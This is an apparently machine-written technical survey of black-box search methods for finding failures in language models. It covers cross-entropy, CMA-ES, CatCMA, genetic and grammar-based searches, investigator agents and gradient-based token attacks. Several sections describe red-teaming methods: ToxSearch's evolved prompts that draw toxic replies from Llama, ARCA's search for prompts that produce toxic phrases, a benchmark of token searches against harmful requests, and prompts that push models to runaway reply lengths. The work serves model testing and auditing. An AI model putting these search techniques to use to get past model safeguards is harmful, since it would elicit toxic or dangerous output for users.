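A categorical distribution lists a separate probability for each token, so the numbering of the tokens doesn't matter. To search over prompts of 20 tokens, a tester can keep one such list for each position, shift its probabilities towards the best prompts after each generation, and leave the rest of the CMA-ES loop unchanged. Researchers call such methods estimation-of-distribution algorithms.

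### Counting tokens in the best prompts

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, has the simplest update. Write p_i(v) for the probability of token v at position i. If the search draws each position independently, a prompt x = (x_1, …, x_L) has probability

p(x) = p_1(x_1) · p_2(x_2) · … · p_L(x_L).

After each generation, the method keeps the best N_e prompts, the elite, and chooses the probabilities that would have made the elite most likely. It does this by maximising the sum of ln p(x) over the elite. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so each position can be handled separately. If token v appears n_i(v) times at position i in the elite, that position contributes

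Σ_v n_i(v) ln p_i(v).

Moving a little probability from token u to token v changes this sum in proportion to n_i(v)/p_i(v) − n_i(u)/p_i(u). At the maximum no such move helps, so the ratio is the same for every token in the elite. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this gives

p_i(v) = n_i(v)/N_e.

The new probability of a token is therefore its share of the elite at that position. A token that happens to be missing from the elite gets probability zero and can never return, so users normally mix in the old value:

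p_i(v) ← (1 − α) p_i(v) + α n_i(v)/N_e.

Population-based incremental learning (PBIL), which Shumeet Baluja published in 1994, uses almost the same rule for strings of bits. It moves the probability of a 1 at each position a small step towards the bits of the best candidates, or of the single best candidate in the simplest version. Applying this rule to each token in turn, with equal weights for the elite, gives the smoothed formula above.

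In this example, each prompt has three positions and the vocabulary has four tokens: "every", "long", "river" and "fully". The score is again the fraction of the length limit left unused. Every token starts with probability 0.25 at every position. The eight samples and their scores are invented.

| Rank | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every river fully | 0.20 |
| 2 | every long river | 0.30 |
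| 3 | long river fully | 0.40 |
| 4 | every river river | 0.50 |
| 5 | river long every | 0.70 |
| 6 | fully every long | 0.80 |
| 7 | long fully every | 0.85 |
| 8 | river fully long | 0.90 |

The table below shows the update with the best four as the elite and α = 0.2. Each cell lists the values for "every", "long", "river" and "fully", in that order.

| Position | Share of the elite | New probabilities |
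|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0, 0.25, 0.75, 0 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.20 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 |

The chance of drawing "every river fully" rises from 1.6% to 3.7%. With α = 1 it would be 28%, but no later prompt could begin with "river" or "fully".

### The link to CMA-ES

This update and the core of CMA-ES follow from the same principle. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues, 2011), which Hansen co-wrote, starts with any family of distributions that has adjustable parameters θ. The method gives each candidate a weight w_k based on its rank and changes θ to raise the expected weight. This requires the gradient of ln p(x) with respect to θ, which is the direction in which θ has to change to make x more likely. The gradient is computed from the search distribution's formula, so the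 tester still needs only scores from the model.

The ordinary gradient depends on how the parameters are written, for instance as a variance or as a standard deviation. Ollivier and colleagues therefore use the natural gradient, which gives the largest improvement for a given change in the distribution itself. They measure that change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In practice, this means multiplying by the inverse of a matrix I, the Fisher information:

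θ ← θ + η Σ_k w_k I⁻¹ ∇ ln p(x_k).

For a single bit x that equals 1 with probability θ (a Bernoulli distribution), the gradient of ln p(x) is x/θ − (1 − x)/(1 − θ), and I⁻¹ is θ(1 − θ). Their product is just x − θ, so

θ ← θ + η Σ_k w_k (x_k − θ),

which is incremental learning. The natural gradient also keeps the steps to a reasonable size. If θ = 0.01 and a good candidate has a 1, the ordinary gradient is 100 and the natural gradient is 0.99.

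For a Gaussian with mean m and covariance matrix C, the same recipe gives

m ← m + η Σ_k w_k (x_k − m)

C ← C + η Σ_k w_k ((x_k − m)(x_k − m)ᵀ − C).

These are the mean update and the rank-μ update of CMA-ES. The recipe doesn't produce the evolution paths, the rank-one update or the step-size rule, and CMA-ES also uses different learning rates for m and C.

The recipe and the smoothed cross-entropy method give the same update for a list of token probabilities, provided the weights match. They differ for a Gaussian described by its mean and covariance, because the cross-entropy method measures spread around the new mean.

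The search can average good candidates here because it averages token probabilities, whereas averaging token numbers would make no sense. For example, the midpoint between "river" and "fully" gives each word an equal chance of being chosen.

The weights matter when scores tie. If every candidate gets the same score and the weights add up to 1, the update still moves towards whichever tokens the search drew. Ollivier and colleagues note that weights adding up to zero, with negative values for the worse candidates, remove this effect. If tied candidates also receive the average of their weights, a generation in which all scores tie leaves the distribution unchanged.

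Akimoto and Ollivier (2012) proved in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization* that updates in this family with a step size η of at most 1 never worsen a chosen quantile of the scores, such as the score that the best quarter of samples reach. But the guarantee assumes unlimited samples per generation, and with only a few, chance can move the probabilities in the wrong direction.

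### Two switches

Independent lists can't represent a relation between positions. Suppose a tester starts from the sentence "These tablets are safe" and has two switches, one that inserts "not" and one that changes "safe" to "unsafe". The model gives a wrong answer only when the statement is negative. Exactly one switch must therefore be on, because turning on both produces "not unsafe", which is positive again.

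If the switches are on with independent probabilities p_1 and p_2, a candidate causes the failure with probability

p_1(1 − p_2) + p_2(1 − p_1).

At p_1 = p_2 = ½ this is 50%, and the update gives no direction because each switch is on in exactly half of the failing candidates.

A Gaussian can do better by drawing two correlated numbers and turning on each switch whose number is positive. With correlation −0.9, the numbers have opposite signs with probability

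½ + arcsin(0.9)/π ≈ 0.86.

CMA-ES can learn such a correlation because the failing candidates have numbers with opposite signs.

Independent probabilities can still solve this small problem by converging on one of the two answers. If chance moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the first switch is on in 69% of the failing candidates, so the next update will tend to raise its probability further. At 0.95 and 0.05, 90% of candidates fail. But the search relies on chance to favor one answer first, and this gets harder when several pairs matter at once. If a failure needs ten such pairs to be right, setting each switch independently with probability 0.5 succeeds about once in 1,000 tries, while the correlated Gaussian succeeds about once in five.

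When each position has only two options, a threshold for each position and a correlation for each pair of positions are enough to model pairwise dependence. Tokens have no natural order, so thresholds don't apply to them. The direct equivalent is a table for each pair of positions that gives the probability of every pair of tokens. A 20-token prompt has 190 pairs of positions, and a vocabulary of 50,000 has 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. The tables would therefore have about 475 billion entries, compared with one million if each position had its own independent list of token probabilities.

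Several estimation-of-distribution algorithms save space by modelling only some of the dependencies between variables. *Runtime Analysis of a Multi-Valued Compact Genetic Algorithm on Generalized OneMax* (2024) names MIMIC, BMDA and ecGA as popular examples, and notes that researchers have traditionally applied such algorithms to binary variables. MIMIC links the variables in a chain, so the prompt would still need 19 tables with a total of 47.5 billion entries.

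Ollivier and colleagues used a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that defines a distribution over bit strings and can represent dependencies between the bits. On a simple test function with two best answers, following the natural gradient led to a distribution that produced both, while following the ordinary gradient always led to one that produced only one of them. This would be useful to a tester looking for different kinds of failure, but the experiment used bits rather than tokens.

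### CatCMA

Some tests mix continuous settings with unordered choices. A test of an airline's chatbot might vary a bag's weight and also its type, such as suitcase, violin case or pushchair. *CatCMA* (Hamano, Saito and colleagues, 2024) handles such problems by drawing the continuous numbers from a Gaussian and each choice from its own categorical distribution. The basic updates for both come from information-geometric optimisation, and the Gaussian also uses CMA-ES's evolution paths and step-size rule. The learning rate for the categorical part adapts much as the step size does, growing when recent updates point the same way and shrinking when they cancel out.

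CatCMA also has a margin, which here is a minimum probability for every option. With N unordered variables and K options each, it is

(1 − 0.73^(1/N))/(K − 1).

Once the search has settled on the right options, 73% of candidates have all of them, as with the margin for integers. A larger minimum kept the Gaussian from converging, and a smaller one left some variables stuck on a wrong option.

Hamano and colleagues compared CatCMA with two Bayesian optimisation methods, CASMOPOLITAN and TPE, on artificial functions with 3 to 10 variables of each type and as many options per variable. CASMOPOLITAN did better with few queries, but CatCMA generally did better with more. CASMOPOLITAN's long computing time limited it to 400 queries. The tests of the margin used up to 20 unordered variables, with at most 10 options each.

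In the 2025 version, Hamano and colleagues added integer variables and divided the 27% chance of a wrong value among all the discrete variables. They tested it with up to 15 variables of each type and five options per unordered variable. It found better solutions than three Bayesian optimisation methods, except in some settings with few queries. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 5,000 times as many options as the largest case in either paper.

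CatCMA can fail when discrete and continuous variables interact, even if each discrete variable has only two options. In *Challenges of Interaction in Optimizing Mixed Categorical-Continuous Variables*, Akimoto, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested it on problems with five binary and five continuous variables. They ran 100 instances of each problem, with up to a million queries per run.

In one problem, each switch determines whether a continuous number has any effect. For example, the search might minimise (sx − 1)², where s is the switch (0 or 1) and x is the number. The best answer is s = 1 and x = 1. If x is currently −0.5, turning the switch on gives a score of 2.25 and turning it off gives 1, so the search learns to turn it off. After that, x hardly affects the ranking, and nothing moves it towards 1. CatCMA solved 15% of these instances.

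In another problem, the best continuous values depend on the switches. For example, a chatbot might make mistakes at one weight for suitcases and at another for violin cases. The table shows how many of the 100 instances each method solved as this dependence grew.

| Strength of the dependence | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatCMA | 100 | 99 | 46 | 1 | 0 |
| ICatCMA | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 |

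ICatCMA is Akimoto and colleagues' repaired version, which makes two changes:

- It begins by holding the switch probabilities fixed while the Gaussian adapts. All candidates in a generation share the same switch settings during this phase, so their ranking depends only on the continuous numbers.
- It searches for a rule that computes the continuous values from the switches, x = Vs + b, instead of for the values themselves.

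The first change alone raised the success rate on the problem with inactive numbers from 15% to 99%. Adding the second lowered it to 56%, because the rule turns five continuous numbers into 30 and slows the search. When Akimoto and colleagues combined both kinds of interaction, even ICatCMA solved only 6% to 52% of instances. With a longer first phase, it solved 22% to 81%.

The rule is impractical for tokens because, with 20 positions and 50,000 possible tokens at each, V would need a million coefficients for every continuous number. It also doesn't capture interactions between tokens, which CatCMA still draws independently.

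### Most tokens are never tried

Suppose a search draws a token for each position uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000. After N queries, the chance that a given token has never appeared at a given position is (1 − 1/50,000)^N.

| Queries | Tokens never tried at a given position | Tokens never tried anywhere in 20 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98% | 67% |
| 10,000 | 82% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 14% | almost none |

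A search that narrows its distribution early leaves even more tokens untried. At two given positions, 10,000 queries can try at most four in a million of the possible token pairs.

The last column suggests a way to save queries. If a token has roughly the same effect wherever it stands, the tester can use one shared list for all 20 positions. Each token then appears about four times in 10,000 queries, but a shared list can't represent word order.

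A minimum probability can't solve the coverage problem. For 20 variables with 10 options each, CatCMA's formula gives each option at least a 0.17% chance, or an average of one appearance in about 580 candidates. With 50,000 options per variable, that minimum falls to one appearance in 3.2 million. No formula can guarantee every option more than one appearance in 50,000 candidates on average, because the 50,000 probabilities have to add up to 1.

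Trying a token once also gives little evidence about its effect. When a 20-token prompt scores well, all 20 tokens get credit, though most of them may not have affected the score. For 20 positions, CatCMA by default samples only 12 prompts per generation, however large the vocabulary is. At almost every position, those prompts contain 12 different tokens, so the six tokens from the better-scoring half each become more probable because of a single result.

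Over many generations, this luck causes genetic drift, in which probabilities wander towards 0 or 1 even though the options don't really differ in score. *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms for Multi-Valued Decision Variables* (Ben Jedidia, Doerr and Krejca, 2023) showed that with r options per variable, drift becomes significant roughly r times sooner than with two-valued variables. The tester can counter drift with larger generations or smaller updates, but both take more queries.

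They also analysed a test function that counts how many positions are right before the first wrong one. With n positions, a method close to the unsmoothed cross-entropy method solves it within a number of queries proportional to

r (ln r)² n² ln n.

Going from 10 options to 50,000 multiplies this bound by about 110,000. The bound applies to finding one exact sequence, which is harder than finding any one of many failing prompts, but it shows how steeply the difficulty can grow with vocabulary size.

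### Shortening the vocabulary first

The main published use of categorical distributions for prompts avoids the problem by discarding most of the vocabulary. *Black-Box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (Diao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced BDPL, which learns prompts that improve a model's accuracy. BDPL treats 50 prompt positions independently, usually with only 100 options for each.

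The options are words and short phrases from the task's training sentences. Diao and colleagues split the sentences wherever two neighbouring words rarely occur together, then kept the pieces that appeared often enough. They limited the list to 50 to 200 entries because longer lists made the search unstable or made it diverge.

One likely reason is the update rule. BDPL follows the ordinary gradient and uses the sizes of the losses rather than their ranks. For each token it draws, its gradient contains the factor 1/p, where p is the token's probability. This factor starts at 100 with 100 options and would start at 50,000 with a full vocabulary. The natural gradient would cancel it, but would not remove the noise from trying each token so rarely.

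With 8,000 calls to RoBERTa-large, BDPL averaged 45.8 points over 11 tasks. Black-Box Tuning, which uses CMA-ES to search for soft prompts, averaged 43.1, and prompts written by hand averaged 36.4. BDPL beat Black-Box Tuning on eight of the 11 tasks, although many of the differences were within the variation between runs. BDPL also works through a text-only interface. On GPT-3 Babbage, it averaged 43.0, against 35.6 for prompts written by hand. The prompts it found were real words in no sensible order, such as "go such time part event city".

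The short list also affects the earlier comparison between BDPL and Sabbatella and colleagues' rounded token numbers. The BDPL scores in Sabbatella and colleagues' comparison match those that Diao and colleagues report, so on MNLI the rounding method searched 117,056 entries while BDPL searched about 100. BDPL's lead on MNLI may come from the shorter list as much as from the categorical distribution.

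In a security study, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, used the cross-entropy method on token sequences against text-embedding models.

With 100 options per position, each token appears about 100 times at each position in 10,000 uniformly drawn prompts, and each pair of tokens appears about once at any two given positions. The tables for all pairs in a 20-position prompt shrink from 475 billion entries to 1.9 million. A tester could then model at least a few of the dependencies.

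But the search can't find a failure that needs a token missing from the list. This hardly matters for improving accuracy, since many different words help a little. Suppose, however, that a failure needs a suitable token at each of three positions, and that 50 of the 50,000 tokens are suitable for each position, with no overlap. A random list of 100 tokens contains a suitable one for a given position about 10% of the time, and for all three about 0.1% of the time. The tester therefore has to choose the list based on what might cause the failure, for example by taking words from prompts that have already come close to causing one.

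## How do methods that edit text directly compare?

A search for failures doesn't need vectors if it can change the text itself. *Tuning without Peeking* (2025) notes that evolutionary algorithms work in any space where someone can define a random change to a candidate, whereas CMA-ES needs a Gaussian. Replacing a word is such a change, and the result is still text, so the tester can run the model on it without rounding, projecting or decoding.

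Five kinds of method produce text directly. They differ in which texts count as neighbours, what carries over from one round to the next, and what feedback they need.

| Method | Neighbours of a text | What carries over | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token substitution | The same text with one or a few tokens replaced at random | The best text so far, or a short list | Scores that rank the texts |
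| Genetic algorithm | The text with a word or sentence changed, or mixed with another text | A population of good texts | Scores that rank the texts |
| Rewriting by a language model | Whatever the model writes when shown earlier texts | Good texts, often with their scores | Scores, or written criticism |
| Trained investigator model | None, since the model writes each text from a description of the target behaviour | The investigator's weights | A graded reward or output probabilities |
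| Another model's gradients | The same text with a token replaced, chosen with the help of the gradient | The best text so far | Scores, plus the weights of the second model |

Random substitution and basic genetic algorithms store good texts but don't record which changes worked, so they have nothing like CMA-ES's covariance matrix C.

### Evolving descriptions of objects

*Why Are You Wrong?* (Preintner, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared a genetic algorithm with random search on three models that match descriptions to 3D objects. Each model receives two objects and a description of one of them, and gives each object a probability. The searches started with 1,000 descriptions that all three models got wrong and replaced words until the model picked the right object. This is the reverse of a failure search, but the search problem is much the same because both aim to push a probability past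 one half.

If q is the probability of the right object, they maximised

r(q) + similarity to the original description,

where r(q) = 2q − 1 for q below 0.5 and r(q) = 1 above it. A description with q = 0.3 gets −0.4 plus its similarity, and one that works gets 1 plus its similarity. Once the model picks the right object, the search therefore only tries to stay close to the original wording.

Both methods tried 620 descriptions per case. Random search picked an earlier description and replaced one content word. The genetic algorithm also favoured the better descriptions and combined them. The table shows how often each method found a description that worked.

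| Model | Random search | Genetic, words from the whole vocabulary | Genetic, words suggested by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point clouds | 99.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| ResNet | 94.5% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| ViT | 94.6% | 99.4% | 97.4% |

On ViT, selection cut the unsolved cases from 5.4% to 0.6%. But the success of random search shows that this problem was easy, since changing a few words was usually enough.

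The new descriptions were also worse than the success rates suggest. GPT-4o-mini judged about 81% of those made with the whole vocabulary to be dissimilar in meaning to the originals, although the similarity measure in the score averaged above 0.8. With words suggested by the language model Qwen, it judged 50% to 61% to be dissimilar. In one version of the search, one of the most common changes was from "thick" to "thin", which reverses the description. This is also a problem when testing for failures, because an edit that changes a text's meaning may also change the right answer, so the model's new answer may not be a failure.

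### Which edits lead to toxic replies

Shelar and Desell, in *ToxSearch* (2026), evolved prompts to elicit toxic replies from Llama 3.1 8B. They started with 100 harmful questions from public datasets. A second copy of the model edited the prompts, and Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored each reply from 0 to 1.

In each round, the search applied ten kinds of edit to two or three parent prompts and merged each pair of parents in two ways. This produced 22 or 36 new prompts per round, for a total of between 1,100 and 1,800 over a 50-round run. Early versions with a fixed population size quickly converged on one topic and found no toxic replies. Shelar and Desell therefore let the population grow and counted a prompt as elite if it scored at least 70% of the best score so far.

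They ran the search ten times. The table shows seven of the twelve operations. An attempt is invalid if, for example, the editing model refuses or writes something other than a question.

| Operation | Invalid | Became elite | Elite among valid new prompts | Average change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with its opposite | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% | −0.06 |
| Replace a word with a synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% | −0.06 |
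| Hide a word and fill the gap | 28.0% | 5.6% | 8.3% | −0.06 |
| Paraphrase | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% | −0.07 |
| Add typing errors | 53.6% | 3.0% | 6.4% | −0.07 |
| Write a new prompt based on the ten best | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | −0.18 |
| Join similar sentences from two prompts | 0% | 2.0% | 8.7% | −0.06 |

Shelar and Desell have only weak evidence for their conclusion that small word changes give the best return. After they corrected for 66 comparisons, only one pair of operations differed significantly in how often they produced elite prompts, although 34 pairs differed in how often they produced invalid ones. Writing a new prompt based on the ten best produced elite prompts most often, even with its invalid attempts counted. An invalid attempt uses a call to the editing model but presumably no query to the model under test, so this operation looks even better when queries to that model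 are limited.

All twelve operations lowered toxicity on average, so the search made progress only by keeping the edits that raised it. If the changes were Gaussian, an average of −0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.12 would mean that 31% of edits raised toxicity. Some of the average drop is probably due to chance, because the model samples its replies at random and the search scored each prompt only once. Some parents therefore had high scores by luck, and even an unchanged copy of such a parent would tend to score lower the next time.

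The 437 distinct elite prompts scored between 0.28 and 0.60, with an average of 0.34. Most of them would not count as failures if the threshold were 0.5. On six other models, their average fell to between 0.16 and 0.24. Shelar and Desell conclude that transfer is strongest within the Llama family, but their results don't support this. The prompts averaged 0.16 and 0.19 on the two smaller Llama models, which refused many of them, and 0.24 on Qwen 2.5.

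Without a random-search baseline, it is also unclear how much evolution added beyond having a language model write many prompts. But Shelar and Desell mention that EvoTox, an earlier system that evolves one parent at a time, outperformed random search.

Sorokin and colleagues provide better evidence, since their genetic search over features of a test found more failures than random search did. Their safety test has 5,600 combinations of features, so a run of 1,000 tests can cover up to 18% of them, while one of their navigation tests has more than 11 million combinations. When the search combines two tests, it swaps unordered features, such as the type of venue, instead of doing arithmetic on the numbers that encode them. They explain that arithmetic could favour values at the ends of a list whose order means nothing. The order of token numbers is also meaningless.

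### Archives and grammars

A grammar restricts a search to well-formed prompts. In *Diverse Prompts*, Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025) used one to build prompts from optional parts, such as a role for the model, worked examples and an instruction to reason in steps. Each candidate is a list of choices, and its neighbours differ in some of those choices. Like Munshi and colleagues, they kept the results in a MAP-Elites archive, but they were looking for prompts that make a model answer accurately rather than failures.

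The experiments covered seven tasks and four models. Each run used 25,000 queries to test 500 prompts on 50 questions apiece. MAP-Elites found good prompts for more than 60% of the archive's cells in 21 of the 28 runs, while random search did so in 6.

However, a prompt counted as good if the model using it got more than 55% of the questions right, and six of the seven tasks had only two possible answers. A model that guesses between two equally likely answers gets more than 55% of 50 questions right about 24% of the time. With about 20 prompts per cell, at least one is likely to pass by luck and stay in the archive. On the only task with three possible answers, both methods found good prompts for just 20% of the cells. The experiment shows that MAP-Elites produces more varied prompts than random search, but it gives much less evidence about their quality.

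In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025) also used a grammar to improve accuracy, but they evolved sequences of edits to a handwritten prompt. A sequence might swap two phrases, delete a word and then paraphrase a sentence. The best sequences contained 35 edits on average.

They followed this with a local search that changes one number in the sequence, such as the one that selects which sentence to paraphrase. To save queries, they trained ten small neural networks on the prompts they had already scored and used them to predict the scores of neighbouring sequences. They tested only 50 neighbours, the 25 with the best predicted scores and the 25 for which the networks' predictions varied most. A tester could screen possible failure prompts in the same way, as long as similar texts tend to get similar scores.

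Across four tasks and three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, the final prompts beat the handwritten ones in 11 of 12 cases, once by only 0.1 points. The average relative gain was 56%. Two methods that leave the rewriting to a language model did much worse. PromptWizard gained 5% and OPRO lost 12%. In one case, OPRO's prompt replaced the two allowed answers with different words, and accuracy fell to zero. How well rewriting works depends heavily on the model that does it, since OPRO improved the prompt on three of the four tasks with a larger model of 32 billion parameters.

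### Can a language model find what it wouldn't write?

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) object in *TROPT* that when a language model proposes the texts, the search is limited to what that model would write itself. If so, the search could miss the strange inputs that a tester most needs to find.

The objection is partly right, but what a model writes depends on the text it is given. Suppose a model would write a certain failing prompt only once in 100 million attempts. If four successive rewrites lead to that prompt, and the model has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one, a search can find it in about 400 attempts. This only works if each rewrite improves the score, because otherwise the search would not keep the intermediate texts.

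In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026), such a search raised GPT-4o-mini's average score over four kinds of task from 38.4 to 47.1 after the first generation and 70.1 after the last. More attempts alone would account for some of this gain. But in the word-guessing game that Agarwal and colleagues used, showing the model selected earlier guesses worked far better than asking it for more guesses.

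Feedback doesn't remove the other limits on what a writer model will produce, as the refusals in ToxSearch show. Random token substitution can reach any string, but a 20-token prompt has about a million variants that differ in one token, so a tester can try only a small fraction of them. Combining rewriting with token substitution would cover more kinds of text than either alone.

### Training a model to write the prompts

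The methods described so far start again for every new failure. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) instead trains an investigator, a language model that receives a target reply y and writes a prompt x to produce it. The aim is for the investigator to approximate

p(x | y) ∝ p(x) · p(y | x).

Here p(x) is the probability of the prompt in ordinary language, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model under test gives the target reply. The product favours natural prompts that produce the reply, much like the search for the most likely failure in a driving test. Without p(x), the investigator could settle on gibberish that produces the reply. Training also rewards variety, because the investigator should match the whole distribution, not just find its peak.

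The target can be an exact string or a written description of a behaviour, such as giving dangerous medical advice. If the target is a description, a judge has to supply the reward.

Ben-Tov and Sharif note that an investigator takes a lot of training but can then be used for many inputs. If training takes a million queries and a separate search takes 10,000, the investigator saves queries after about 100 targets. It would therefore suit a laboratory that tests for hundreds of behaviours better than an auditor who tests for one. An investigator may also repeat the kinds of prompt that worked in training and miss others.

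### How much gradients help

When Jones and colleagues framed the search for failures as discrete optimisation in 2023, they still used gradients. Their algorithm, ARCA, changes one token at a time. If g is the gradient of the objective with respect to the embedding at some position, replacing token u with token v changes the objective by about

g · (e_v − e_u),

where e_u and e_v are the tokens' embeddings. One gradient therefore gives a rough ranking of all 50,000 possible replacements, and the algorithm computes exact values only for the best few. The approximation gets worse as the distance between the tokens grows, so Jones and colleagues averaged gradients taken at several random tokens.

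In one test, Jones and colleagues searched for prompts that make GPT-2 produce a given three-token toxic phrase. Among the phrases that at least one run of any method produced, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and an earlier gradient method, AutoPrompt, 29%. GBDA, which uses gradients to adjust a categorical distribution for each position, succeeded 4% of the time. They listed auditing a model through its public interface, without gradients, as an unsolved problem.

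A tester who can't get gradients from the model under test can use an open model's gradients to choose promising token replacements, then score them on the tested model. This helps only if the two models respond to text in similar ways. Jones and colleagues took 100 prompts that made GPT-2 produce toxic comments and tried them on GPT-3, where about 20% also produced toxic text.

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 methods that search directly over tokens, using four open models, 15 harmful requests and three random starts for each request. Each method searched for tokens that would raise the probability of the model beginning its reply with a given text. They ranked the methods by how well they did this with the same compute limit, roughly what one standard gradient-based run needs to score 256,000 candidates.

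The two best methods both used gradients and had average ranks of about 3 and 3.5 out of 14. The usual gradient-based baseline ranked about 4.5, and the best gradient-free method about 5. These last two methods are effectively tied, because differences of less than 1.48 are not statistically significant. Gradients did help the top-ranked method, since the best gradient-free method is a version of it that replaces the gradient with random numbers, and its average rank was worse by about 2.

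Ben-Tov and Sharif found a similar ranking of the methods when they scored them by how harmful the replies were, and when they repeated the comparison on text-embedding models. The ranking was less stable at a thirtieth of the compute.

None of the 14 methods adapts a covariance matrix, so the benchmark doesn't test CMA-ES. But it includes two methods that use gradients to optimise a continuous version of the prompt and then convert it to tokens. Both ranked below the best gradient-free token search. If converting to tokens hurts performance this much even with gradients, it will probably hurt CMA-ES at least as much, because CMA-ES uses only the ranking of its candidates.

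These results may also overstate how well the gradient-free methods would work in practice. All the methods had access to the model's full output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and 256,000 queries could be far beyond a tester's budget. The benchmark also provides little evidence about borrowed gradients, since the top-ranked method used gradients from the model under test.

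### What a fair comparison would need

Success rates from these studies aren't directly comparable because the studies had different goals. Preintner et al. corrected wrong answers, Shelar and Desell maximised toxicity, and Santos et al. and Hazman et al. improved accuracy.

Even on one task, the budget can change which method does best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three evolutionary strategies driven by language models on five optimisation tasks, varying both the number of independent starts and the number of rounds per start. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with one start was the best with forty. The strategies were searching for programs, but the same could happen with prompts, so a comparison at one budget may not hold at another.

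A brief search found no test that compared CMA-ES with any of these text-editing methods on the same text task and with the same budget. The closest comparison on text is by Diao and colleagues, who compared soft prompts found by CMA-ES with learned token probabilities, but they used both methods to improve accuracy, not to find failures.

Two studies compare or combine CMA-ES with language models, but their candidates are lists of numbers, so CMA-ES never has to produce text. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compares CMA-ES with language models that use earlier points and their scores to propose the next one. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) combines the two in a method called Centaur, which tunes the settings of a training run. On 30% of trials, a language model receives the proposal from CMA-ES, along with the algorithm's mean m, step size σ and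 covariance matrix C, and may replace the proposal with its own. A model with 27 billion parameters replaced it every time, and one with 0.8 billion did so 95% of the time.

A fair test on text could use the same language model to write the prompts for both methods. CMA-ES would choose a short vector for the model to turn into a prompt, while the rival method would show the model the best prompts so far and ask for a new one. A third version would have the model write prompts without any feedback. All three would have the same starting information, judge and number of queries, and the tester would repeat the comparison at several query limits. Any advantage of CMA-ES would then have to come from the way it searches.

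## How rare a failure can be found, and does finding it show how often it occurs?

A search may find a one-in-a-million failure in a few hundred queries or may need several million, depending mostly on whether the score changes as inputs get closer to failing. Finding the failure doesn't show how often it happens, because the search shifts its sampling distribution towards failures. A tester can sometimes correct for this, but many searches on text don't provide the probabilities needed to do so.

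### When the score is flat

When every candidate has the same score, CMA-ES drifts at random. Hansen designed the step size σ not to tend to grow or shrink in this case, because growth could make the search diverge whenever the scores carried little information, and shrinkage could make it settle too early.

Hansen's example program includes a way to escape a plateau. If the best candidate ties with the one 70% of the way down the ranking, the program multiplies σ by an extra exp(0.2 + c_σ/d_σ), which is about 1.3 in 100 dimensions. Ten such generations make the cloud of candidates more than 13 times as wide. This helps if scores start to differ somewhere beyond the plateau, but not if the score is flat everywhere except at the failure.

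In that case, no search does better than random sampling without repeats. Until the first failure, every query returns the same answer, so the tester could have chosen all the queries in advance. If the tester has no reason to suspect any prompt more than another, as with shuffled token numbers, every list of N different prompts is equally likely to include a failure, including a list drawn at random.

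Prior knowledge changes this, because a tester who suspects that an airline's chatbot mishandles musical instruments can ask about violins first. A language model that writes test prompts has similar knowledge, even if it is given no scores.

### Reaching a rare failure in steps

Suppose one prompt in a million gets a reply that reaches the model's limit of 20,000 tokens. One prompt in 100 gets a reply of at least 1,000 tokens, one in 100 of those gets at least 5,000, and one in 100 of those reaches the limit. A search that can draw new prompts from the level it has already reached needs about 100 queries per level.

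| Reply length | Share of all prompts | Average queries, random sampling | Average queries, level by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 in 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 tokens | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 20,000 tokens | 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 300 |

The step-by-step search needs about 630 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, while random sampling needs three million. If the failure occurred in one prompt out of 100 million, the step-by-step search would need only one more level.

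The difficulty is drawing new prompts from the last level, because the tester usually has only a few prompts that reached it and has to vary them while keeping the replies long. The levels also have to lead toward the failure. If the longest replies come from a strange token that otherwise produces short ones, selecting for moderately long replies moves the search away from that token.

Eshra and colleagues applied this idea to language models using subset simulation, a method engineers developed to estimate small failure probabilities. They draw 200 numbers from a Gaussian, turn them into 40 vectors in the embedding space of an open model, and replace each vector with its nearest token. The model under test receives the resulting text. From 1,000 such prompts, they keep the 100 with the longest replies and vary the underlying numbers at random. They accept a variation if its reply is also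 long enough and it passes a second rule, which keeps the samples at the relative frequencies they would have under the Gaussian.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the search went through these levels:

| Reply length | Share of samples from the previous level |
|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

With 3,700 queries, multiplying the shares gives an estimated probability of 0.000335, or about one in 3,000. The same number of random prompts would produce about one failure on average, too few for a useful estimate. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3% from 1,900 queries. In nearly all of its longest replies, hidden reasoning used the whole limit and the model returned no visible text.

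In four tests on more common failures, the method's average estimates agreed with those from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer failures, and they warn that tied scores can bias them. The two commercial models sampled their tokens at random, so a prompt could advance to the next level because of one lucky reply.

### Rare replies to one prompt

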